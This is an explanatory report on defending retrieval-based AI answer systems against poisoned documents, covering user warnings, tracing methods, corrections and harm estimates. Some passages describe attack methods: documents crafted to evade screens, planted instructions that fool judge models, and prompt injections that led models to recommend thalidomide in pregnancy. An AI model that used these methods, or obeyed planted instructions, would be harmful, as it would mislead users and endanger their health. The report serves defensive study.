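*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* reports two experiments in which a total of 1,223 people read a misleading article written by AI. An advance warning about AI-generated information lowered people's general trust in such information but didn't significantly reduce the article's influence on their reasoning. In the first experiment, a disclaimer had no effect. In the second, debunking the false information reduced its influence, but only debunking combined with the advance warning removed it entirely.

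General information about AI can increase trust. Li and Aral showed some participants Google's explanation of how AI Overviews work, which covers strengths and weaknesses and mentions "high quality web results". The explanation had no effect on average, but it made people without a college degree more willing to share the answers.

Teaching people to be suspicious has a different drawback, because it would lead them to reject some correct answers along with some poisoned ones. Tulin, Pantazi and colleagues showed people videos about how ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney can produce political disinformation. Afterwards, participants were more likely to classify online news as false, but no better at telling true stories from false ones.

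### Hedges, highlights and confidence labels

A system can instead mark individual answers as more or less certain. Warren and colleagues tested this with 5,151 American AI users, each of whom saw a screenshot of one chatbot exchange. The question was about house plant care, a physics calculation or the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and the answer was right or wrong. Some screenshots had no reliability indicator. Others had a confidence label, a percentage, a more prominent confidence message, icons showing sources, or sources with a sentence about how much they agreed.

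On average, participants rated the right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and the wrong ones 3.63, so they could barely tell them apart. The type of indicator accounted for only about 0.2% to 0.3% of the variation in ratings of accuracy and trust. These comparisons combine high-confidence and low-confidence versions, so they don't show how much a low-confidence label alone would lower trust. The differences between indicators largely disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right.

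Interviews with eight users showed why a figure such as "85% confidence" is hard to use. Some thought it was the chance that the answer was right, others the share of the answer that was accurate, and others the share that came from the cited source. One believed high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so no further check was necessary.

Cautious wording can make an answer more persuasive. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated how likely factual claims were to be true, or how far they agreed with an opinion, before and after reading an AI response. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs most. Very confident ones also shifted beliefs, but fewer people changed sides than after moderately confident ones. After responses that expressed low confidence, people more often moved away from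 the AI's position, frequently because they had misunderstood it.

More direct hedges have worked in some experiments. Wu and colleagues describe earlier work by Zhou and colleagues in which phrases such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to verify an answer themselves. Wu and colleagues also describe a test by Kim and colleagues (not the team that developed RAGDefender) in which people relied less on incorrect suggestions when answers began "I'm not sure, but...". This is the best evidence here that a hedge can protect readers, but Warren and colleagues note that the result depended heavily on the exact phrasing. Yazan and colleagues report that participants in this test answered medical questions less accurately with the AI than without it, even though they could search the web.

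Highlighting doubtful passages has a similar drawback. Warren and colleagues cite an experiment in which highlighting reduced reliance on wrong answers but also made people reject more correct ones. Li and Aral found that coloured highlights lowered trust even when some of them marked text as highly certain. People who saw the highlights also clicked less and spent less time on the answer, so the highlights seem to have made them dismiss the answer rather than investigate it.

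All of these signals depend on the system being less certain when it is wrong, and poisoning breaks that link. If the only page about a subject confirms a false claim, a model may be confident in it, and a label stating that the sources agree would be accurate. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, most answers that repeated planted content expressed no doubt. A better signal would be based on the evidence behind the answer, such as how many independent sites support it and whether any page contradicts it.

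### What to warn about, when and how often

Suppose a warning makes people 20 percentage points less likely to believe a false answer and 5 points less likely to believe a right one. These figures are invented, but they match the pattern of caution affecting both kinds of answer. If the operator shows the warning on every answer and one in 100 is false, the warning prevents an average of 0.2 false beliefs per 100 answers and makes people reject about five right answers, or about 25 for each false belief prevented.

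If the system shows the same warning only on answers that have a 50% chance of being false, every 100 warnings prevent ten false beliefs and 2.5 true ones. A warning is therefore far more useful when it appears on answers that are more likely to be false, even if its wording is no more persuasive.

A warning can also name the doubtful claim. A customer of the shoe shop who reads "AI can make mistakes" doesn't know what to check. A more useful warning would be "The official returns page gives 30 days. A forum post gives 14, and we couldn't confirm it." If only one page covers the subject, the system can still report the source and date: "We found this claim on only one website, which published it three weeks ago." Software can produce this warning without judging whether the claim is true. It would also appear on some genuine news, so the operator would need to exempt trusted sources such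 as the shop's own returns page.

Research on timing slightly favours putting the correction first. The International Panel on the Information Environment, a Swiss-based scientific consortium, combined 60 effects from 24 publications with 33,801 participants. According to the Social Science Research Council's *New Synthesis Report*, corrective information was the most consistent remedy when people received it before the false content, making that content seem less accurate by a small to moderate amount. Labels had modest effects on average, but these varied so widely that the report advises against relying on labels alone. All 24 publications were randomised trials, according to Tech Policy Press' *A policy playbook to inoculate the public against AI text falsehoods*. They covered AI-generated misinformation in general, including deepfakes, rather than poisoned search answers.

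The two experiments in which an advance warning failed and debunking worked don't necessarily contradict this. The warning was against AI-generated information in general, while a correction supplies the facts about a particular claim, so a message's content may matter more than its timing.

In an on-screen answer, the system can put the correction before the false claim or right next to it. A customer who reads "14 days" in the first line may never reach a caveat in the sixth paragraph, where Meta AI put one in NPR's test. An operator that discovers the problem only later has to find and notify the people who saw the answer, which is much harder.

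How often to warn is harder to settle, because none of these experiments measured how many warnings people see before they start to ignore them. Yazan and colleagues cite an estimate that 88% of the statements in information-seeking conversations contain claims worth checking, so warning about all of them would clearly be too much.

Suppose the system in the earlier screening example shows a warning whenever the screen flags a passage. Someone who asks ten questions a day would see about four false warnings a day if the false-positive rate were 5%, and about one every ten days if it were 0.1%.

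The system can reduce false warnings by warning only when removing the flagged passage changes the answer. This requires a second model call for flagged questions, and a genuine page could still trigger a false warning if it is the only source for an answer.

An operator can test a warning on volunteers over several weeks, with a mix of right and wrong answers. The test should count how many wrong answers people believe and how many right ones they reject, since trust ratings alone would have made the banners in the flattery experiment look more protective than they were. If people open fewer sources per warning as the weeks pass, the system is probably warning too often.

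### Munich's ruling on Google's AI Overviews

A warning may not protect the operator from legal responsibility either. On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich granted an interim injunction against Google over false AI Overviews about a publishing house and its subsidiary (LG München I, 2026). In January, searches for a company name plus the German word for "scam" had produced summaries that accused the publishers of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions and using changing names. The court barred Google from repeating most of the disputed claims, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation.

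The summaries carried links to sources, a menu with further information and a heading that identified them as AI overviews. Google argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly, DW reports. The court rejected this argument, regarding the overview as a self-contained statement that gave readers no sign that its content might be unreliable. It also pointed out that Google was undercutting its own product by portraying it as largely untrustworthy (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*).

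Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, notes that the legal theory is more unusual than the false statement. German courts had treated ordinary search engines as only indirectly responsible for the content of other people's pages, but the Munich court treated the summary as Google's own content and held the company directly liable. Under that reasoning, Google couldn't rely on the European rules that limit the liability of hosts and search engines for material supplied by others.

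The ruling isn't final. Google said in June that it planned to appeal, and that the case was about "specific and narrow errors" rather than how AI Overviews work in general.

*Google is liable for its AI Overviews, German court rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a case about false statements rather than poisoning. The court found that the AI had confused the publishers with disreputable firms and invented connections that appeared in none of the linked sources. The court argued in part that Google could have compared the summary with those sources. If a planted page had contained the accusation, that comparison would have found a match. The argument that the summary is Google's own statement could still apply to a planted page, but this case didn't test that.

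## Tracing the poisoned document and correcting past answers

Once somebody reports a false answer, the operator can look for the document that caused it, remove that document and correct the people it misled. Suppose a customer complains that the shoe shop's assistant gave the return period as 14 days instead of 30. The shop then has five things to do:

1. Save the question, the retrieved passages and the answer before anything changes.
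2. Find the passage that caused the answer.
3. Remove that passage and its near-copies.
4. Run the affected questions again.
5. Tell the people who received the false answer.

In tests, the better software methods for finding a poisoned passage correctly classify at least 97% of the passages they examine. The bigger problems are that nobody may report a convincing falsehood, and that the operator may have no way to reach the people who believed it.

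### What to save

*Needle-in-RAG* (Cui and Liu, 2026) describes a record that lets an investigator replay an answer exactly. For each question, the system stores the ranked list of retrieved passages, the passages that went into the prompt, the full prompt and the reply. Keeping this record needs no extra calls to the model.

Without a record of the text the system retrieved, the investigator has to repeat the search, which may return something else. Small changes to the collection matter little. For example, one tracing method stayed accurate when researchers added ten relevant texts per question after the error. But if the attacker has since restored a page's original wording, repeating the search won't reveal the poisoned text.

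### How tracing works

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAGForensics, the first tracing system built for RAG. Given the reported question and the wrong answer, the system retrieves the five most relevant passages. A language model then judges whether each passage pushes towards that answer, whether or not the answer is true. The system sets aside any that do and retrieves replacements, repeating this until it has five that don't.

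RAGOrigin, which Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Who Taught the Lie?*, developed later, uses scores instead of a single judgement:

1. It ranks the collection by similarity to the question and has the model answer from the first five passages alone, then the next five, and so on. It stops when half of these blocks no longer produce the wrong answer. If five planted passages fill the first block and the second block is clean, the search stops after ten passages.
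2. It gives each of these passages three scores: its similarity to the question (ES), how well a small language model can predict the question from the passage (SC), and how well that model can predict the wrong answer from the passage and the question (GC).
3. It puts the three scores on a common scale and averages them: RS = (ES + SC + GC) / 3.
4. It sorts the passages into two groups by this average and treats the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

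Cui and Liu's method, RAGCharacter, searches inside a passage for the words that caused the wrong answer. It hides part of the logged prompt, runs the model again and checks whether the wrong answer disappears. If a quick first attempt fails, it hides whole passages, then sentences, then phrases, and finally shortens the best candidate. This is useful when someone has changed one sentence on a genuine page, because the shop can repair that sentence and keep the rest.

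TRACE works without a report. In *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) use gradients to measure how strongly each token in the retrieved passages affects the model's tendency to begin a confident answer. A gradient shows how much a small change in the input would change the output. In the balanced setting, TRACE treats a word or phrase as suspicious if it is among the most influential in at least four of the five passages. A second check then looks for influential words that recur in at least three passages.

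| Method | What it needs | What it identifies | Result in its developers' tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGForensics | A reported question and wrong answer | Passages that support the wrong answer | 97.4–99.6% of passages classified correctly |
| RAGOrigin | A reported question and wrong answer | Passages responsible for the wrong answer | 97–100% classified correctly on Natural Questions and HotpotQA |
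| RAGCharacter | A suspect answer and its logged prompt | The words responsible | Average overlap with the planted text of 0.69–0.98, where 1 is perfect |
| TRACE | Access to the model's gradients, but no report | A poisoned set of passages, and often the attacker's answer | 88% of poisoned sets caught, with false alarms on 13% of clean ones |

Because the first two methods examine only a few passages, after something has already gone wrong, they avoid most of the false alarms that screens raise. RAGOrigin wrongly flagged at most 3% of clean passages. If the search covers five clean passages, it would wrongly flag one or more of them in at most about one of every seven reports. It took about two seconds per report on a powerful machine. General tools for document attribution, which Tran and colleagues describe as identifying the passages that most influence an output, did much worse. One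 of them, ContextCite, classified only 64–76% of passages correctly in tests by Zhang and colleagues.

Like the screens, TRACE would give mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. If attackers target one question in 1,000, fewer than 1% of its alerts would be right. It also gave false alarms in 39% of tests on a small group of questions where at least three clean passages supported the right answer. Chen and colleagues recommend it only as a first check, and they don't claim it can catch an attack that uses only one planted document.

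Tracing is harder when a system searches several times before it answers. *When Failures Propagate* (2026) points out that changing an early search result can change what the system searches for later. If the system gives a better answer after a suspicious passage is removed, its later searches may also have changed, so the improvement doesn't prove that the passage caused the error.

### Deliberate poison and honest mistakes

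A wrong answer may come from the model itself. The operator needs to rule this out before using RAGOrigin, because it always labels one of its two groups as poisoned. Zhang and colleagues propose asking the model the question without any documents. If it gives the same wrong answer, the documents probably didn't cause the error. This test correctly identified 97% of errors that occurred without an attack. RAGForensics instead removes the suspicious passages and runs the question again. If the model still gives the same wrong answer, the cause is probably the model.

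Neither test shows that anyone acted deliberately. If the shop once had a 14-day return period and forgot to delete the old notice, the model wouldn't output "14 days" without retrieved documents, and removing the notice would correct the answer, just as with a poisoned document. The shop should remove the notice in either case, but it needs to know who wrote it before accusing an employee or blocking a supplier.

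### Falsehoods that nobody reports

People report a mistake when they run into its consequences. If the assistant says customers have 60 days, someone will complain when the shop refuses a return on day 45. If it says 14 days, a customer whose shoes start to hurt on day 20 may keep them and never learn that the answer was wrong. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues described earlier, people were no more likely to check wrong answers than right ones, so many false answers probably go unreported.

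Slanted opinions are even less likely to lead to a usable report. RAGForensics can't trace attacks meant to cause random errors rather than one chosen answer, because the reported answer gives too little information.

An operator can look for some errors without waiting for users to report them. The shop could ask its assistant 100 important questions every night and compare the replies with answers that an employee has approved. This would catch the false return period within a day, provided the planted page also affects the answer to the question as worded in the test. A fixed list of questions can't cover everything people ask a web search engine.

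An attacker could also report a correct answer as wrong so that the operator removes the genuine document behind it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that RAGOrigin is vulnerable to this attack and recommend that a person verify each case. Moving a suspicious document out of the search index is also safer than deleting it, because the operator can restore it and still has the evidence.

### Removing the text and running the questions again

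When a poisoned passage is removed, a planted near-copy may take its place. RAGForensics and RAGOrigin search beyond the first five results, so they can find copies that ranked too low to affect the reported answer. RAGCharacter examines only passages that were in the prompt.

After Zhang and colleagues removed all the text that RAGOrigin traced, attacks succeeded on at most 1% of questions. Removing the text that RAGForensics traced worked nearly as well against attacks that produce false answers, but four attacks designed to make the system refuse still succeeded on 55–97% of questions. Instructions in the planted text had misled the language model that was supposed to judge it.

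These tests covered the targeted questions, but a passage may also have affected questions nobody reported. The shop should search its log for every prompt that contained the passage and run those questions again. It should also search the collection for the false claim, check other documents from the same contributor and clear any saved answers. If the assistant regularly imports files from a supplier, the shop also has to block the bad version from being imported, or the next import will bring it back.

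Removing the false page can still leave the system without a page with the correct answer. For errors that come from the model, Zhang and colleagues suggest adding a correct text designed to rank among the top results for the question. This could also help in a data void.

### What records cost in privacy

How much an operator can repair depends on what it has stored. With no log, it can remove the poisoned document but can't tell how many answers were wrong. It can count them if it has logged each reply with the numbers of the documents used. To contact the people who received those answers, it also has to know who they are.

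That last piece of information is the most sensitive. Questions to a health or legal service can reveal an illness or a planned divorce, and a workplace assistant's prompts may contain salary files. Anyone who steals the log gets all of this.

The operator can reduce the risk by storing each passage's number and version instead of its full text, as long as it keeps old versions elsewhere. It can also store contact details separately under a random code and let only a few employees connect them to the answers. Or it can show the correction in the user's saved conversation, so that nobody has to read the question or send an email. All of these measures still require some link between a person and an answer.

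Deleting records early protects privacy but limits later correction. If the shop deletes each log entry after 30 days and learns of the false answer on day 90, it can't identify anyone who asked in the first 60 days.

### Repairing answers from the open web

The shop controls its collection and knows many of its customers. A search engine can remove a page from its own results, but the page stays online, where other services can retrieve it and its author can copy it to a new address. Many readers don't sign in, so the search engine may have no account to notify.

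NPR tested AI summaries with questions about false foreign stories and sent Microsoft the questions that its summaries had failed. Afterward, those questions no longer produced a summary. Google said it had already updated its responses to some of the questions. DuckDuckGo said it asks users to flag answers and fixes them "continuously".

All three descriptions concern fixes to individual questions or answers. Such fixes are quick, but a differently worded question might still retrieve the same page. Microsoft's change also leaves users with no summary. None of the companies told NPR that it had contacted people who saw the earlier answers.

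Publishing accurate text may have a wider effect than blocking questions one by one. According to NPR, Morgan Wack and other researchers found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve models' answers once the articles are in the training data. That step can take months, but a system that searches the web could use such an article as soon as a search engine lists it.

### How many people a correction can reach

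A simple calculation shows how much the time until discovery matters:

false answers = answers per day × days until the report

recipients the operator can reach = false answers × share it can contact

As an example with invented figures, suppose a system gives 20 false answers a day, each to a different person. A shop can contact 70% of those people because they were signed in, while a public search engine can contact 5%.

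| Situation | False answers | Recipients who can be reached | Recipients who can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop, report after 3 days | 60 | 42 | 18 |
| Shop, report after 30 days | 600 | 420 | 180 |
| Shop, report after 90 days, log kept for 30 | 1,800 | 420 | 1,380 |
| Search engine, report after 30 days | 600 | 30 | 570 |

Finding the error after 3 days instead of 30 prevents 540 false answers. If the error is reported on day 30, 600 people will have received the wrong information, some of them weeks earlier. Even if the shop could contact every customer, some would not read the correction. Early discovery therefore does more good than a better contact list.

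### Whether a correction undoes the belief

People often keep using false information after they learn that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2026) reviews the research and reports that even detailed corrections rarely remove the effect completely. Corrections work better when they replace the false account with another explanation. "You have 30 days. Our assistant told you 14 because someone had altered a page, which we have now restored" should therefore work better than "The return period is not 14 days." Repeating a claim also makes it seem truer, which is a reason to mention the false figure only once.

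Who delivers the correction may affect how much users trust the system afterward. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with a friendly chatbot that made a false claim about health, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. Later in the conversation, either the same chatbot, an "expert" chatbot or a web page corrected the claim. All three corrections reduced belief in the claim about equally. People whose chatbot had corrected itself rated its trustworthiness at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.8 in the other two groups.

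This suggests that an assistant can deliver its own corrections without making them less effective. But participants saw the correction within the same 15-minute session, so the experiment can't show how well one sent three weeks later would work. With 40 people per group, it could also have missed modest differences in belief. The higher trust isn't clearly a benefit either, since users have good reason to be more careful with a system that someone has just poisoned.

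Correcting one claim doesn't seem to help people judge the next one on their own. In a month-long study by Rani and colleagues, 67 people judged whether news items were real, with and without help from a chatbot that argued from evidence. The chatbot improved their accuracy by an average of 21% when they had its help. By the fourth week, their accuracy on new items without help had fallen by 15.3%.

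Some people will have acted on the false answer before any correction arrives. A customer who believed the 14-day limit may have worn the shoes outdoors after it passed, and worn shoes can't be returned even within the real return period. The shop could compensate everyone logged as having received the false answer by accepting their late or worn returns.

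## Estimating the harm that remains

An operator can combine the results from each step to estimate roughly how many people will still be misled by poisoned documents. In the example below, a system that answers a million questions misleads about 52 people, or about 133 if its screen performs as badly as one screen did in a stricter test. Most of the inputs are guesses, so the example is more useful for showing which guesses change the totals most than for the totals themselves.

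### From a million questions to 52 misled people

The estimate multiplies the share of cases left after each step:

residual harm = N × t × r × m × a × b × s

N is the number of questions, and t is the share of those questions about a subject that an attacker has targeted. For these targeted questions, r is how often the system retrieves a poisoned document, m is how often screening misses it, and a is how often the answer then adopts the false claim. b is the share of readers who believe the answer, and s is the average harm to each of them, accounting for the chance that the person acts on it. Without s, the formula gives the number of people misled.

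| Step | Input | Measured or assumed | What is left of 1,000,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question is on a targeted subject (t) | 0.1% | Assumed | 1,000 |
| The system retrieves a poisoned document (r) | 90% | Assumed | 900 |
| Screening misses it (m) | 30% | Assumed | 270 |
| The answer adopts the false claim (a) | 30% | Assumed | 81 false answers |
| The false answer carries a warning | 26.8% | Measured in the Abu Dhabi experiment | 22 with a warning, 59 without |
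| The reader believes it (b) | 50% with a warning, 70% without | Assumed | 52 people misled |

Only the warning rate in this estimate was measured, and it comes from planted pages on the open web, so it may not apply to other systems. The assumed 30% miss rate is too low for some screens. RAGuard missed 76.3% of planted passages after researchers removed a giveaway from them. At that rate, 687 poisoned documents would reach the model, leading to 206 false answers and about 133 misled people.

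The share of questions on targeted subjects, t, is probably the least certain input. Robertson, Williams and colleagues (2025) provide a rough substitute in *Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*. They sent Google 1.4 million queries from social media posts that told people to search for something, and trained a model to recognise results pages dominated by unreliable sites. The model classified between 0.44% and 1.16% of the pages as low-quality data voids, depending on the date. With those rates as t, the example gives 230 to 607 misled people. That range is probably too high for ordinary traffic, because such posts often lead people to poor results, and a poor results page may not contain a planted document.

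### Why multiplying the steps can mislead

Multiplying the rates for each step gives a correct estimate only if each rate is measured on documents that got through every earlier step. Published tests usually measure one step at a time, often with different documents, but an attacker can write one document to get through every step.

Suppose half of the 900 retrieved documents are crude. The screen misses 5% of these, and the model would adopt the claims of 5% of them. For the other half, which are careful, both rates are 55%. The average is then 30% at each step, as in the example, and multiplying the averages again gives 81 false answers. But the careful documents alone produce 450 × 0.55 × 0.55, or 136. Most of the documents that the screen caught would not have changed the answer. If every document were careful, there would be 272 false answers.

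Attackers have good reason to write careful documents. *ToxicRAG* (2026) describes an attack that uses a single document per target, designed to meet the retrieval and generation conditions together. Kumar and Sahaym tested their own screen against an attacker who knew how it worked and could find out whether it let a document through. The screen missed 97.7% of this attacker's documents, compared with 1.5% to 11.8% of ordinary test passages from the same collection. At that miss rate, about 170 people would be misled, even if the model still adopts only 30% of the false claims.

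The steps can also depend on each other in ways that help the defender. Rewriting a document to pass a screen may make it harder to retrieve or weaken its false claim. Kumar and Sahaym therefore count an edit as a successful attack only if the document passes the screen, the system still retrieves it and its claim is intact.

A single setting can affect several steps. Pereira and colleagues compared 432 configurations and found that fetching five passages instead of two raised the chance of including a planted one by about nine percentage points. The extra passages might also contradict the planted one, so r would rise while a fell. Screening that wrongly removes clean passages leaves the model with less evidence against the planted claim, which makes the model more likely to adopt it.

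It is safer to measure several steps together, by planting test documents and counting the false answers that come out at the end.

### Health questions and adversarial documents

*Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (Amirshahi, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed figures on medical answers. The researchers used 27 questions about general treatments, such as whether zinc supplements improve pregnancy, and 22 about COVID-19. Human assessors had already identified helpful and harmful web documents for each question. The researchers added documents that a language model had written to mislead. The model wrote the strongest of these from scratch to argue for the wrong answer.

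Six models received one document at a time, and another model judged whether each answer agreed with the medical consensus. The table shows the share of answers that agreed when the question was worded neutrally.

| Document given to the model | GPT-5, general | GPT-5, COVID-19 | GPT-4.1, general | GPT-4.1, COVID-19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6% | 86.3% | 88.9% | 86.3% |
| Helpful | 98.7% | 94.8% | 98.2% | 95.3% |
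| Harmful, from the web | 43.4% | 80.2% | 37.7% | 70.3% |
| Strongest adversarial | 2.6% | 31.1% | 4.4% | 19.2% |

GPT-5 could answer most of the general questions correctly without any document, but it almost never did so after reading the strongest adversarial document. It resisted adversarial documents better on COVID-19 questions. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that developers may have trained models more heavily against misinformation about the pandemic. If so, good results on famous falsehoods would not reliably predict how a model handles a planted page about an obscure supplement.

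Helpful documents restored much of the accuracy. When the user's wording favoured the right answer, GPT-4.1 was right on 2% of general questions with the strongest adversarial document alone, and on 39–45% when a helpful document accompanied it. With eight helpful documents and two adversarial ones, it was right on nearly every question. With two helpful documents and eight adversarial ones, it was right on 4%. The adoption rate in the formula therefore depends on the other documents retrieved as well as on the model. It could be close to zero for a well-covered treatment and above 90% in a data void.

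In one test, a reranker picked ten passages for each question, and about 94% of its picks on general questions were adversarial. GPT-4.1 then answered 13% of those questions correctly. This result probably exaggerates the danger, because adversarial documents made up over three-quarters of the collection. The other tests skipped retrieval, so they measure only what happens after a poisoned document reaches the model.

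Medical systems also perform worse when documents conflict, even without an attack. In *Contradictions in Context* (2025), a score for how closely answers matched reference texts fell by 18.2% on average when models received the most contradictory documents instead of the most relevant ones. An operator who plants test documents can run the same questions without them to distinguish errors caused by poison from those the system already makes.

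Poison can also affect more than one question. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) studies attacks on systems that retrieve medical images as well as text, including attacks that work even when the attacker doesn't know what the user will ask. Such an attack would raise t above the one question in a thousand assumed in the example.

### A shop's policies and the open web

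In a closed collection like the shoe shop's, the main remaining risk is an insider who falsifies the official returns page.

Suppose the assistant gets a million questions a year and 5% of them, or about 137 a day, are about returns. Suppose also that it repeats the false return period every time and 70% of customers believe it. The assistant would mislead about 290 people if a nightly test caught the error after three days, and about 2,900 if nobody noticed for 30 days.

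If such an edit happens once in ten years, the average with the nightly test is 29 victims a year. But all 290 victims in that decade would come from one incident, so the shop should limit the size of a single incident as well as the average. It can repair most of the damage afterwards.

For health questions on the open web, where such repairs are harder, a direct measurement can replace the worked example's guesses for retrieval, screening and adoption. In the Abu Dhabi experiment, Guerra and colleagues found that 149 of 504 replies, or 29.6%, cited or used the planted page. The three guesses multiply to 8.1%. At the measured rate, a thousand questions on targeted subjects would produce 296 answers that draw on poisoned pages, which together would mislead about 191 people.

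That figure reflects the effect of any ranking and safeguards the three commercial products applied. It applies only to data voids, and the invented claims covered politics and business as well as health. The figure should be far lower for a common treatment with many good pages about it.

### Harms by severity and reversibility

The same number of misled people can be tolerable in one service and unacceptable in another. If a shop's system misleads 52 customers and each loses £60 on shoes they could have returned, the shop can repay the full £3,120. If a medical system misleads 52 patients and one takes a fatal dose, compensation cannot undo the harm.

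| Harm | How severe | Whether anyone can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Medical decisions | From a useless purchase to death | Often not, once someone has taken a drug or delayed treatment |
| Money lost | From the price of a pair of shoes to life savings | Yes, if somebody refunds it |
| Damaged reputations | From a lost customer to a failed business | Partly, because some readers never see the correction |
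| Shifted opinions | Small for each person, but possibly affecting many | Rarely, because there may be no single false statement to correct |
| Withheld answers | Usually an inconvenience, but serious in an emergency | Usually, if the person can ask elsewhere in time |

Medical harm varies enough to need its own classes. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), five clinicians graded unsafe recommendations by their consequences, whether patients could recover, and whether regulators warn against the treatment. They rated recommending red ginseng for diabetes as moderate harm because it could delay proper care. They rated oxycodone for a severe cough as high harm and thalidomide in pregnancy as extremely high.

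The researchers then added hidden instructions to patients' messages. Three small models gave the unsafe recommendation in 94.4% of 108 conversations, with rates above 90% in every class, so an operator can't assume that models will resist the most dangerous claims best. In a smaller test of more advanced models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each recommended thalidomide in all five conversations, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in four of five. But the instructions were in the user's message rather than a retrieved document, so these rates may not apply to poisoned collections.

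*AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) classifies the harms of AI-generated falsehoods in general. It lists false claims about the risks and effectiveness of treatments among the direct harms to health, and cites a Facebook fraud victim who lost £50,000. A false payment detail in a question-answering system's response could cause a similar loss.

Removing the source may not undo the harm. In early 2024, researchers led by Almira Osmanovic Thunström at the University of Gothenburg published two blog posts and two research preprints about an invented eye condition, bixonimania. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were treating it as real by April. Some did so when users asked about discoloured eyelids without naming the condition, so people could be exposed without knowing the term.

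Scientists also cited the preprints, even though at least one of the preprints stated that the entire paper was made up. The preprint server has since removed both, but that doesn't correct the papers that cite them. The case is imperfect evidence about retrieval because the chatbots may have learned about bixonimania in training.

### What ordinary search would have told the reader

Some of the 52 people would have reached the wrong conclusion without AI. *Can You Tell Me?* (Bink, Risius and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a randomised trial with 261 people. Each person used a search page to answer one of three health questions, such as whether traction helps lower back pain. One group saw ten ordinary links. Another group also saw an AI overview from a model that the researchers had instructed to give the wrong answer.

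Of the people who saw only links, 65.9% answered correctly, compared with 43.2% of those who saw the false overview. Both groups were about equally confident. The overview therefore misled an extra 23 people in 100, while 34 in 100 were wrong even without it. At that rate, the 81 false answers in the example would mislead about 18 extra people instead of 52. This adjustment is rough because each group had fewer than 90 people, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 37 points.

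The links did poorly partly because of their content. Two of the three treatments don't work, but result snippets saying that a treatment works were twice as common as snippets saying it doesn't, and people strongly preferred to click on the positive ones. A planted page that promotes a useless remedy would benefit from the same preference in either kind of search.

The overview also made people less likely to look further. Of those who saw it, 64% opened at least one result, compared with 85% of those who saw only links. Across the whole trial, people who opened a result were right 62% of the time, compared with 40% for those who opened none, though this may be because more careful people clicked more.

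A planted page can also appear in ordinary search results. Guerra and colleagues argue that users can at least see the odd mix of blogs and fringe forums and the lack of reputable sources on a results page, but not in a written answer. But search engines seldom warn people. Robertson and colleagues found Google's banner for low-quality results on at most 0.021% of pages, and on none by September 2024. In NPR's test of false foreign stories, chatbots had fewer complete failures than ordinary search results, so the comparison depends on the subject.

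Ordinary mistakes are probably far more common than successful poisoning. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* reports that Google's overviews answered 91% of a set of tricky factual questions correctly in February 2026. Even if only 1% of ordinary answers were wrong, a million questions would produce 10,000 mistakes, compared with 81 false answers from poisoned documents.

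Health answers have a worse record. In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) put 3,611 health questions to Google in September 2026. Physicians had named specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claims to avoid for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of those overviews made at least one. The questions were longer and harder than most searches, and a language model graded the answers. The overviews' sources scored slightly lower than the top five ordinary results on four of six measures of credibility, but the researchers didn't test whether those results would have led people to better answers.

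Poisoning still deserves separate attention because an attacker can choose the subject and the error. Ten thousand random mistakes might include few dangerous ones, while 81 poisoned answers could all give the same harmful dose.

### What a claim of containment should state

A vendor that claims its system contains poisoned documents should give a buyer enough detail to rebuild the estimate. The claim should state:

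1. **The attacker.** How many documents can the attacker plant, through which sources, and with what knowledge of the system?
2. **The open channels.** The claim should list everything a reply can still do, such as display links or load images, because a low rate of false answers doesn't rule out a data leak.
3. **The operating point.** The claim should give the screen's threshold, miss rate and false-positive rate, measured on traffic like the buyer's.
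4. **Tests by people who know the defence.** The testers should try to change the final answer, since getting past one filter may not be enough to do so.
5. **The refusal rate.** *Evaluating Reliability Asymmetries in Chinese Factual Search and AI Answers* (2026) compared nine search engines, language models and AI overviews. Their accuracy was similar when it counted only definite answers, but their ranking changed when it counted uncertain replies as errors. A system can likewise report few false answers because it gives few answers.
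6. **A severity limit.** The claim should name the worst harm the system might still do and the subjects on which it won't answer from unverified documents.

To be 95% confident that attacks succeed on fewer than 5 in 100 targeted questions, a tester needs 59 independent attempts that all fail. For a limit of 1 in 100, the tester needs 299 attempts that all fail. These results apply only to the kinds of attack tested.

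The shoe shop might say, "If a supplier plants up to two documents, the assistant gives a false return period in fewer than 5 of 100 tests. It refuses at most 3 of 100 questions that our clean documents can answer. Replies are plain text, and we refund any customer who loses money because of a wrong answer." To complete the claim, the shop would add the screen's threshold and false-positive rate, and say who ran the tests and what they knew about the defence. A buyer could then see that the claim doesn't cover an employee who edits the returns page.
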